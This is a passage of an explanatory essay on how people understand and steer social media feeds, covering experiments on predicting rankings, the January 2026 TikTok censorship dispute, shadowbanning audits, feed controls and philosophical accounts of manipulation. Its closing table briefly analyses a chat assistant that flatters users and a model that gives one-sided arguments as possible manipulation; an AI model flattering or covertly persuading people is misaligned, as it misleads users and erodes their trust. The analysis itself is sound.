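The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each to one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm. Each person first spent at least a minute studying a feed of political posts from X, some that the algorithm ranked very high and some that it ranked very low. They then trained on ten pairs of new posts, guessing which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each guess whether it was right. The test had 30 more pairs without feedback, and people earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct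 answer beyond the 15 expected from random guessing.

People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time otherwise. Guessing would give 50%, so the gap in knowledge is larger than the gap in scores. Someone who knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest will get k + (1 − k)/2 of them right on average. A score of 85% then corresponds to knowing 70% of the answers, and a score of 54% to knowing 8%.

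Algorithms that met all three conditions scored at least 79.6%, while those that failed one or more scored at most 61.6%. Popowski and colleagues found no sign that meeting only one or two conditions helped. The software's complexity mattered little, since people could predict the toxicity model but not a simple count of pronouns.

This result may be partly circular. If "available" means that an idea comes to mind easily, we would expect people to fail to guess rankings based on ideas that don't. The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, which helps, but they classified the algorithms by their own judgement. Some of the algorithms are also ones no company would build, such as one that ranks posts by the odd digits in their like and view counts. The result is more persuasive for algorithms that aren't compact, because people failed to predict these even when every ingredient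 was familiar.

### Good predictions from wrong theories

Popowski and colleagues also asked people to describe the algorithm in their own words and graded how closely each description matched the real one. Only 133 of the 1,250 people (11%) had a closely matching theory, and all but eight of them had worked with an algorithm that met all three conditions. People whose theory matched completely were right 97.5% of the time. The right theory was therefore easy to apply, but most people had trouble finding it.

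People whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55% on the test pairs, but about 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with a theory that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. One woman ranked the shorter post higher and scored 87%, although her algorithm ignored length and used likes, retweets and views. The two rankings happened to agree most of the time in this collection of posts. People whose algorithm put the most-liked posts first, but who thought it used replies or views, lost no accuracy because those counts put the test pairs in the same order.

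Such a theory works only as long as the coincidence lasts. One of the 25 algorithms ranked posts by writing quality, and its order agreed with a ranking from least to most toxic for 85% of pairs. A user who thought this feed was burying abuse would predict it well. But they would be puzzled when a kind, badly spelled post sank to the bottom, and its writer might be wrong about why nobody had seen it.

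Wrong theories mostly came from what was easiest to see. Among people whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used engagement. They had seen like and view counts on every post and presumably knew that real platforms use them. People in the earlier interviews also reasoned from what they saw on the screen.

### Why a feed with many signals is hard to predict

Popowski and colleagues expect most feeds on the large platforms to fail the test because these feeds combine many signals. The general idea of engagement is available, since people know about it and can see the counts. But the particular combination of signals isn't compact, and people can't apply it as the algorithm does because they don't know the weights.

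A user can know which signals a feed uses and still be unable to predict which post will rank first, because the order also depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a feed uses only likes and replies. Post A has 900 likes and 20 replies, and Post B has 200 likes and 60 replies. If one reply counts as much as w likes, A scores 900 + 20w and B scores 200 + 60w, so B ranks first whenever w is greater than 17.5.

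A user who doesn't know the weights can be sure which of two posts will rank higher only when one is ahead on every signal. If n signals vary independently, this happens in 2 × (1/2)ⁿ of all pairs, which is half of them with two signals, one in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten.

Real signals are correlated because popular posts tend to get more of every kind of engagement, so a theory about replies can predict a ranking by likes. Prediction is harder when the signals diverge, as with a provocative post that draws many replies but few likes, or when some signals, such as blocks and reports, count against a post.

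On a feed like X's, users can't see the inputs either, because the formula uses predicted probabilities for each viewer, not the visible counts. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a platform could help by showing users a score or explaining the weights more precisely, though they note that companies may refuse because people would use the information to game the ranking. Publishing the weights is not enough by itself, since some people wrongly concluded from them that one report cancels 468 likes.

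It is hard to say how well people would do on a real feed. The experiment made the task easier by keeping the algorithm fixed and by pairing posts from the top eighth of the ranking with posts from the bottom eighth, whereas a real feed selects from posts that have mostly done well already. On the other hand, people use a feed for years, not 20 minutes, and most feeds are personalized. Popowski and colleagues did not test personalized rankings but suspect that "it picks what I like" may be an available and well-aligned idea. That idea would probably predict the topics of posts much better than it would predict their order. Predicting topics is enough for someone who wants entertainment, but it won't help them work out whether the app is hiding a subject from them.

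### Whose purposes: TikTok in January 2026

A feed could meet all three conditions and still serve someone else's ends. If it always put one party's posts first, users would learn to predict it within minutes without learning who had arranged it or why. Some purposes leave no trace users could notice. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes a confidential TikTok review that Bloomberg uncovered. According to the review, the company had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. Two senators accused TikTok of doing this to find out whether protecting people would cost it money. People in that group may have predicted their feeds quite well but had no way to know about the test.

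When people theorize about an algorithm's purpose, they often have to reason from who owns the company. On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors. One of the largest was Oracle, a technology firm run by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that they couldn't upload videos criticizing Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out immigration raids, or that such videos got no views. Some of the videos were about Alex Pretti, whom a federal agent had just shot dead in Minneapolis. Many users concluded that the new owners were censoring them.

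According to the Associated Press's *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), TikTok said that a power outage at a data centre had caused slow loading, failed uploads and a bug that showed creators zero views on videos that people had watched. Oracle attributed the outage to a winter storm. Some users acted on the censorship theory anyway. The analysis firm Sensor Tower found that people were deleting the app at more than twice the usual rate, although the number of daily users still rose by 2%.

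If the owners were suppressing politics, political posts should have become rarer while cooking posts stayed as common as before, whereas a server failure should have reduced both. Eight academics checked this in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public posts containing political keywords, including "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with posts containing "recipe" or "oscar". According to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), the analysis used viewing figures for more than 100,000 videos.

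Posts on all these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage. Posts about ICE and the Minneapolis shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also collapsed, then began to recover. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the censorship theory, but weaker evidence against other forms.

| What TikTok might have done | What the data could establish |
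|---|---|
| Blocked public posts about ICE or the shootings on a large scale | Very unlikely, since recipes and the Oscars fell too and the political posts came back |
| Removed or hidden a small number of posts | Not ruled out, because the totals would barely move |
| Hidden anti-Trump posts but left other posts with the same keywords | Not ruled out if it was rare, or if extra pro-Trump posts made up the numbers |
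| Put less politics in people's For You feeds | Not tested directly, because the researchers had total views and not individual feeds |
| Blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages | Not tested, because the researchers could not see private messages |
| Made small changes to the ranking algorithm | Not ruled out |

TikTok's explanation fits the private messages least well. Some users who tried to send the name of Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender whose connection to Trump had troubled the administration for months, got an automatic notice that the message might break TikTok's guidelines, which an outage doesn't obviously explain. Reporters found that this happened to only some accounts, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026). TikTok said that it had no rule against the name and was looking into the cause.

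California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review and said that his office had "independently confirmed instances" of suppressed content critical of Trump (Fortune, 2026). According to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*, the office said it had tested this by sending a message containing "Epstein" and had received the notice. The test confirmed what users had seen but did not establish who had caused it or why.

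The users' theory was understandable, given a new owner with a known political ally, a sudden change and a zero on the screen. Their general suspicion that the feed could favour one side also had some support. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with accounts that the researchers controlled. The skew was towards Republican content, according to an earlier version of the work, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). But the experiments took place before the change of owner, so they can't support the claim that the new investors had interfered.

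Someone who rightly distrusts an owner can still be wrong about what the owner did on a particular Sunday. The *Good Authority* researchers worry about a harmful effect of such mistakes, which they call the "suspect's dividend". If people will accuse a company of political favours whether or not it does them, it has less to lose by doing them. The researchers offer no evidence that any company has reasoned this way, but the possibility is a sensible reason to want accusations to be accurate.

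### Shadowbanning and the right to one's own observations

Shadowbanning means making a user's posts less visible without telling them. Part of the dispute about it is over what the word means. The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning* explains that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally denied doing it but were using an older, narrower definition, and that most platforms will admit to reducing the visibility of some posts. *Do Not Recommend* (Gillespie, 2022) names YouTube and Facebook as the companies that have acknowledged this most clearly. They reduce the visibility of "borderline content", which almost breaks their rules. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), platforms typically notify neither the author nor the viewers.

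When a creator's audience shrinks, the platform may therefore have reduced the visibility of their posts without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey on how people decided that a platform had shadowbanned them. The most common method, at 44%, was noticing a drop in likes, views or similar figures, and 42% had checked whether their posts were visible from a second account. Checking from a second account is a better test for a total ban, but it won't reliably detect a post that the platform has only ranked lower.

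Comparing figures can mislead researchers as well. In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of debates over Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. When they treated every hourly count as a separate piece of evidence, they calculated a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ that chance would produce the gap in views per follower between the two sides of the Israel and Palestine debate.

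The trouble is that a video's views at three o'clock are nearly the same as its views at two. The readings of a single video had a correlation of 0.98, and there were about 184 readings for each video on one of the three subjects. The standard correction divides the number of readings by

1 + (184 − 1) × 0.98 ≈ 180,

so 173,050 readings contained about as much information as 960 independent ones. Even these were not fully independent, because the videos came from a few dozen accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no true difference could exist, the hourly method still announced a significant gap 95% of the time.

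When they compared whole accounts instead, they found almost no difference in reach on any subject. They conclude that moderate or large suppression is unlikely, but this favors TikTok slightly more than the evidence supports. The comparison for Trump involved just 31 accounts, and the range of plausible results was wide. At one end of that range, an account from one side would have greater reach than an account from the other about three times in four, which many creators would call suppression. The data are also all from April, so they can't show whether anything had changed since January.

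According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing." In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) used interviews with 17 influencers, along with posts, blogs and videos, to study how Instagram's influencers responded to such denials. Cotter argues that platforms can exploit their position as the apparent experts on their own algorithms to make users doubt what they know. She calls this "black box gaslighting", after the term for a system whose workings outsiders can't see. Cotter points out that the company's account is also partial, and that users may have noticed something it leaves out.

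This is a good argument about who gets believed, but seventeen interviews can't show how often the influencers were right. The idea also becomes dangerous if people apply it to every denial, because then nothing a company says could count against a theory. TikTok's explanation in January fitted most of what outsiders could check. But Guinaudeau, one of the *Good Authority* researchers, told NPR, in the report that Michigan Public carried, that outsiders could not verify what TikTok says about changes to its algorithm, which makes a denial of such changes weak evidence either way.

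A user's observation can be accurate even if their explanation for it is wrong. TikTok confirmed users' reports that their videos showed zero views, but users were guessing when they said the owners were hiding the videos. Giving up that guess gives them no reason to give up the report, but Cotter worries that a confident denial from the company can make people abandon both.

### Feeling that one understands

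People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings tended to be lower.

People can make the same mistake about a feed. One participant in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues thought the algorithm had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. This theory doesn't determine which of two posts comes first, so almost any result is compatible with it, even though it sounds like an explanation. The researchers found that people were sometimes too confident in wrong theories of this kind. They suggest that people keep a loose list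 of factors because it is hard to disprove.

The illusion is probably weaker for feeds than for zips or bicycles, since most people know that companies keep their algorithms secret. Many of the participants said they weren't sure of their answers. Bill could explain in detail how he believed a thermostat worked and what he did with it, yet he called himself ignorant about it. People can overestimate or underestimate how much they know, so their confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge. A better check is to ask them to predict which of two posts they haven't seen will rank higher, and then compare their answer with the feed.

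### What the ranking does to the person reading

Popowski and colleagues measured whether people could put posts in the right order. Someone could do that perfectly and still not know how the feed affects them, for example whether reading those posts had made them angrier or changed how they meant to vote.

The reason is partly that people can experiment with a ranking but not, in the same way, with themselves. A user can like ten cooking videos and see whether more appear. To learn what a feed has done to their opinion of immigration, they would need to know

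effect = opinion after this feed − opinion they would have had after a different feed,

and they only ever have the first of these. Remembering what they thought a year ago doesn't supply the second, because the news, their friends and their own circumstances have changed in the meantime.

Researchers get around this by randomly assigning different feeds to large groups and comparing the averages. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, as Ibrahim and Girmay summarize them, switching people to a chronological feed greatly changed what they saw but had little effect on their attitudes. This suggests caution in assuming that a large change in a feed means a large change in its readers. But an average can hide changes in individuals. If a feed moved half of its users five points to the left and the other half five points to the right, the average change would be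 zero, and none of those users could tell from the result which way they had moved.

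## Using a theory to steer or resist a feed

People can try to change what a feed will show them, even though they can't rerun the past year with a different feed to find out how it affected their opinions. They press "like" on songs they don't enjoy, scroll quickly past videos they want to watch, and look things up in private browser windows. This is called strategic use, changing one's behaviour now to change what the system shows later. Whether it works depends on the user's theory and on how the platform responds.

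### Liking with the future in mind

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, use a simple model of this behaviour. A feed shows a user one item, Z, in each of T rounds. The user responds with some behaviour, B, such as watching, skipping or pressing like, and gets a payoff U(Z, B), which is roughly how much they enjoy that round. A naive user picks whatever pays most at once. A strategic user has a belief about how the algorithm turns past responses into future recommendations, and picks the responses that maximize the expected total over all the rounds:

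E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)].

If only one round is left, the two users behave alike. The strategic user's belief guides their choices whether or not it is true.

Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of cats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the first of two rounds watching the video is worth 3 points and skipping it is worth nothing. In the second round, another cat video is worth 1 point and the usual mix is worth 5. The last two columns add up both rounds.

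| Response to the cat video | Points now | Total if only likes count | Total if watch time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and like | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Watch without liking | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Skip | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The naive user watches the video and has no reason to care about the like button. A strategic user who thinks only likes count will watch without liking and expect 8 points, while one who thinks watch time counts will skip the video and expect 5.

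Suppose the user who skipped was wrong, and only likes count. They get 5 points, but a naive user who watched and didn't press like gets 8. A strategic user with a false theory can therefore do worse than someone who has never thought about the algorithm. The strategic user may not find out, because the feed did what they expected and they never saw what would have happened if they had watched.

### The music player experiment

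To see whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it. They analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or produced extreme figures. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions and behaved in the first as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, told another that it would rely more on listening time, and told a third nothing new. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes.

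The player picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so the music could not explain differences between the groups. People told that likes mattered pressed like or dislike on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered, or about 1.8 times as many (1.9 in the paper's abstract). The group told nothing new fell in between. The listening-time group's instructions never mentioned likes, so these people probably already believed that likes count and pressed the buttons less once they doubted it.

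Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within five seconds of starting them. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm faster, as the model predicts.

One result fits the model less well. People who expect no recommendations have no later rounds to plan for, so how the algorithm learns shouldn't matter to them. But Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the instructions affected these people any less than the others. Habits from Spotify might explain this, or participants might have been helping the researchers by giving them the kind of data they had asked for. The researchers reply that such helpfulness can't explain everything, because expecting recommendations also changed behavior nobody had mentioned, such as how often people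 clicked the player's other controls. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people adjust their responses to what they believe about an algorithm, and somewhat weaker evidence that they do so by planning ahead.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clear strategic use, 28% described none, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. These figures are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic use, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

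Participants described several ways they tried to steer or resist a feed. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar artists wouldn't fill the feed. One person kept many YouTube accounts so that links from friends wouldn't affect the main one. Another searched Google for products to get ads for them. To stay unpredictable, one YouTube user liked videos they disliked, disliked videos they liked, and left the room while videos played.

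The songs were random, so the experiment can't show whether any of these tactics improves a person's recommendations, and finding out would require testing the platforms themselves.

### Whether the buttons work

The easiest theory to test is that pressing "Not interested" makes a feed show less of something. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested it in August 2022 with 139 sock puppets (accounts run by software that imitates a user). Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the subject's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then made 40 attempts to get rid of the subject, using the same method each time.

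Clicking "Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average. The share did not change significantly for accounts that only refreshed the page.

Mozilla's 2022 *Does This Button Work?* had reached a much gloomier conclusion using data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Liu and colleagues, volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each recommended video. When someone clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, in the background.

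| Action on YouTube | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 30% to 45% | 12% |

The two columns measure different things, but that can't be the whole reason why one button scores 88% in one study and 11% in the other. The sock puppets objected to a single subject again and again and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers used the button on anything they disliked and carried on using YouTube, and some may have gone on watching videos much like the ones they had rejected. The sock puppets show what the button can do for someone with perfect discipline, while Mozilla's figure is probably closer to what ordinary users get. (Each homepage figure for a single method and subject also rests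 on only five accounts and 50 recommendations.)

Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. To keep the comparison fair, each account opened the same video every time. That video was about the unwanted subject, so YouTube may have been recommending videos related to it.

They also surveyed 300 American adults, and estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Only about 35% knew of "Don't recommend channel". People who had used the buttons gave "Don't recommend channel" an average of 4.1 out of 5 for effectiveness, and "Not interested" 3.4. Mozilla's results ranked the two buttons in the same order, but the sock puppet results ranked them in the opposite order. One reason may be that users can easily check what "Don't recommend channel" does. After the sock puppets used it,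 the channels they had rejected almost vanished from the homepage, though videos on the same subject remained, nearly all from other channels.

On TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues improved on the sock-puppet method by cloning accounts. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that each copy started from the same point and could then behave differently. In a first test with cooking videos, each behaviour had two accounts, which scrolled through 200 videos each:

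- For accounts that kept watching cooking videos, these made up 30.5% of the feed.
- For accounts that skipped them, the share was 16%.
- For accounts that marked them "Not Interested", it was 4.75%, which the researchers could not distinguish from the feed of an account with no known interests.

They then ran the full experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and in the other five the difference was too small to be sure of. The button's success is notable because the accounts watched each video before rejecting it, which sent TikTok conflicting signals.

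In the last phase, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account saw significantly more of the topic than a twin account that kept objecting. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not Interested". They were least common for sports betting.

A feed isn't clearly at fault if it brings a topic back after an account starts watching it again. An account that resumes watching cooking videos looks like a person who has changed their mind, and most people would want the feed to adjust. The phase also didn't include new accounts that started watching at the same time, so it can't show whether the old interest still affected the feed. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment without having changed their mind. If the feed then brings back the topic,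 it has treated the lapse as a preference. That person needs the control more than someone who is bored with recipes, but is less able to use it as consistently as a sock puppet does.

### Telling the feed in words

Most tools for controlling feeds work by removing content, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). To use "Not interested", for example, a person has to wait for something unwelcome to appear and then reject it. Since 2025, the large platforms have added more ways to ask for content directly, so users have less need to guess which signals count.

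Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced Your Algorithm, a feature that shows users an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram infers they care about and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram introduced it for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Some recommended posts now carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind them. The label is a seam, a visible hint like those FeedVis gave Facebook users, and it shows users an inference they can correct.

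Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* found that the feed adjusted surprisingly quickly, though Instagram had tagged a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users can't ask for fewer ads. When the feature reached the main feed, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) pointed out that they also can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow. Later that month, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that further experiments still left out some of users' biggest requests.

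Other platforms set different limits. TikTok (2025) lets people adjust how often it recommends more than ten broad topics, but says this "won't eliminate any topics entirely". It has also tested a control for the amount of AI-generated material, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content*. Android Authority reported that YouTube users in the United States can describe a custom feed in their own words. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists many controls, including a setting for political recommendations and a feed in reverse chronological order.

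These controls mostly cover what posts are about. A request for less politics applies equally to a calm explanation of a tax bill and a video designed to enrage people about it. Bluesky, a smaller social network, gives users more freedom by letting outsiders build feeds. Users can choose from tens of thousands of these, some of which rank posts by emotional signals as well as by topic or author.

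Being able to ask a feed for anything doesn't guarantee more control over it, because people may still not know what happened to their request. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of a feed-building tool on Bluesky. Participants steered with quick reactions while browsing and with written rules when they had something specific in mind. Their experience depended on whether they could understand what the system had recorded about them and check its effects.

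### Creators and the people who read them

People who post for an audience need a theory about how other people's feeds work. They can't use controls such as "Not interested" on someone else's feed, so they change what they post or try to get others to give the right signals.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) cites work by Karizat and colleagues, who found that some TikTok users believed the algorithm suppresses content by marginalized people. These users deliberately engaged with such content to boost it. If their belief is wrong, a few extra likes do no harm.

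Coded spelling is a riskier tactic. A creator who thinks that a filter looks for certain words might write "cxnsxrshxp" instead of "censorship". This can defeat software that matches exact words. Partly because creators use such codes, Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT classify videos using their descriptions, hashtags and creator profiles, rather than sorting them by hashtag. Its answers matched those of human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. They didn't test it specifically on coded spelling, but a system that reads the whole description can use other clues to a video's subject. A creator could therefore keep disguising words after the tactic has stopped working.

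The tactic can also work against viewers. Meta suggests that a vegetarian might hide suggested posts containing words like "meat" or "steak". If the filter looks only for those exact words, a creator who writes "m3at" evades the viewer's filter as well as the platform's rules. TikTok's newer keyword filters use AI, which may help catch such spellings.

Some creators join engagement groups, whose members agree to like and comment on each other's posts. Their theory is that posts with many likes reach more people. This would probably work on a feed that ranked posts only by their number of likes. But a personalized feed estimates each viewer's interest from the behaviour of similar people, so likes from a group of 30 creators may mostly teach the system that those creators like each other's posts. The members would see their likes and comments increase and could easily mistake this for a wider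 audience.

### Boosting a post together

Larger groups may do better. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The researchers also mention organized campaigns, including one by TikTok readers to support marginalized authors. They use game theory to work out when such a campaign can succeed.

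In one model of a recommender, a table records how much each user engages with each item. The recommender can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns and uses them to fill in the rest. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern. The recommender may discard that pattern and offer the group whatever is popular instead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people each engage with a popular video at a level of 1, and nine others engage only with a niche video at the same level. The model measures a pattern's strength by its singular value, a quantity from matrix algebra, which here is the square root of the number of people. The strengths are therefore √100 = 10 and √9 = 3. If the recommender discards every pattern with a strength of 4 or less, it learns nothing about the niche video and recommends the popular one to the nine people.

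If 30 of the 100 also engage with the niche video at a level of 0.8, although they have no interest in it, the strength of the second pattern rises to about 4.6. The recommender then keeps the pattern and offers the niche video to the nine people who wanted it. The 30 campaigners still get the popular video, because they engage with it at a level of 1. If they had engaged with the niche video at a level of 1.2, the recommender would have given it to them too. Campaigners therefore have to engage with the niche video enough for the recommender to keep the pattern, but less than they engage with the video they want.

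The platform can also gain. Total engagement in the example rises from 109 to 133, which benefits a company that wants to maximize engagement, even if the campaigners see themselves as protesting against the company. Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their model. A company that wants accurate recommendations also gains, because the nine people now get what they like.

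The researchers simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on altered data in which some readers had added niche books and authors to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers whose main interest was the most popular books, far more than a real campaign could expect to recruit. The researchers also give a method for calculating how strongly members should promote niche books, but it requires members to share information, and people who join through a hashtag won't know the recommender's threshold.

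Fedorova and colleagues note that the same kind of analysis could apply to bots or to coordinated negative reviews. A campaign to promote neglected authors and a campaign to promote a product can send a platform identical signals. In both cases, organized strangers steer what a reader sees, and the reader usually has no way to know. The campaign in the model looks harmless because the nine people do want the niche video. Real campaigners have to guess what other people would want, and some campaigners won't care whether they guess correctly.

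### A better feed and a harder target

Steering a feed can protect people by keeping them from seeing videos that might persuade them. A person who clears betting videos from their feed has fewer chances to be talked into a bet, even if they are as easy to persuade as before.

Steering a feed only protects people from influence that they have noticed and want to avoid. People reject posts that bore or upset them, but they have no reason to reject a slanted account of an election that they find convincing, or a post by a favourite runner who is paid to praise a shoe. Someone who asks Instagram for more running videos may succeed in training the algorithm to show exactly what they wanted, and see more of that runner as a result.

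None of these studies measured whether people who steer their feeds are harder to persuade. Cen and colleagues recorded clicks and listening times, and the audits used software accounts instead of people.

Strategic use also gives the platform information. A user who rejects diet videos 40 times has told the company that they don't want them, and perhaps that the subject is sensitive. The audits give no evidence that companies exploit such signals, but having a good reason to send them doesn't undo the disclosure. Newer controls can require users to share more data. YouTube says users must be logged in with their watch history on to request homepage videos in their own words. It also says that videos watched in a custom feed are added to that history and may influence the user's main recommendations.

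Companies can misread the data they collect. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The platform might conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, when they actually like them less and are pressing the like button more often to get different ones. Users could mislead a company further by deliberately confusing it, as the YouTube user who leaves the room while videos play hopes to do.

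But that user also has to go to their subscriptions to find the videos they want. Private browsing has a similar drawback, since it keeps a search from affecting a person's recommendations even when they would have liked the results. People have to give a feed honest signals about what they want in order to steer it well, so hiding from it means giving up some of that control. A theory of the algorithm can help with either steering or hiding, but someone who wants to do both will probably need two accounts.

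## What counts as manipulation, and whether knowing about it ends it

People can use a feed's controls only against influence they have noticed. Many people think of manipulation as influence they haven't noticed, and some philosophers make this part of the definition. If they are right, understanding an influence ends the manipulation by definition, so nobody needs an experiment to prove it.

### Four accounts of manipulation

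*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The weaknesses include common biases, such as following the crowd, and personal circumstances, such as being short of money.

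Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains why this is difficult. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any real tactic qualifies. But if any non-rational influence counts, so does dressing well for a job interview. Moti Gorin avoids both problems by describing manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target is thinking hard.

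A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator can therefore trick a person without lying, by getting them to dwell on something minor. Philosophers disagree about whether the target's state of mind must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think it is.

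Nagging and peer pressure don't fit any of this well, since they need no trickery and are hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore count pressure as manipulation when it falls short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset if he didn't. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

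Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons they can evaluate. Coercion means narrowing someone's options until only one makes sense. Steering is broader than either, and much of it is ordinary. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level steers its customers towards fruit. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it is meant to work without customers noticing, though they add that a good enough purpose might justify it. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think. If the cafeteria put up a sign explaining the placement, the influence would no longer be hidden, but customers might still take just as much fruit.

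### Four cases

The accounts give different answers about feeds, advertisements and chat assistants.

| Case | Hidden influence | Subverted reason | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feed ranked for watch time | Yes, if users can't easily tell what is holding them | Yes, if it works through impulse | Only if it distorts beliefs, feelings or attention | Little, since leaving is free |
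| A clearly labelled advertisement that still works | Only if something beyond the label is hidden | Yes, if it works by association alone | Only if it misleads | Only with something like a countdown clock |
| A chat assistant that flatters | Yes, if the user takes the praise as honest | Yes, if praise replaces reasons | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Not usually |
| A true but one-sided argument from a model told to persuade | Yes, if the user doesn't know about the instruction | Unclear, since the reasons are real | Yes, if the omissions mislead | Only if the model keeps insisting |

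The feed raises a problem about intention. Susser and colleagues require a manipulator who means to influence someone covertly, but a ranking algorithm has no such intention, and its engineers don't know which video will keep a particular person up until two in the morning. Noggle lists several ways out, such as dropping the requirement or blaming designers who took too little care. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes a related approach and defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reason to. A company that keeps whatever raises watch time, whether or not it gives people a reason to stay, fits this description. (Klenk doesn't think careless influence is always wrong, since parents often use it on small children.)

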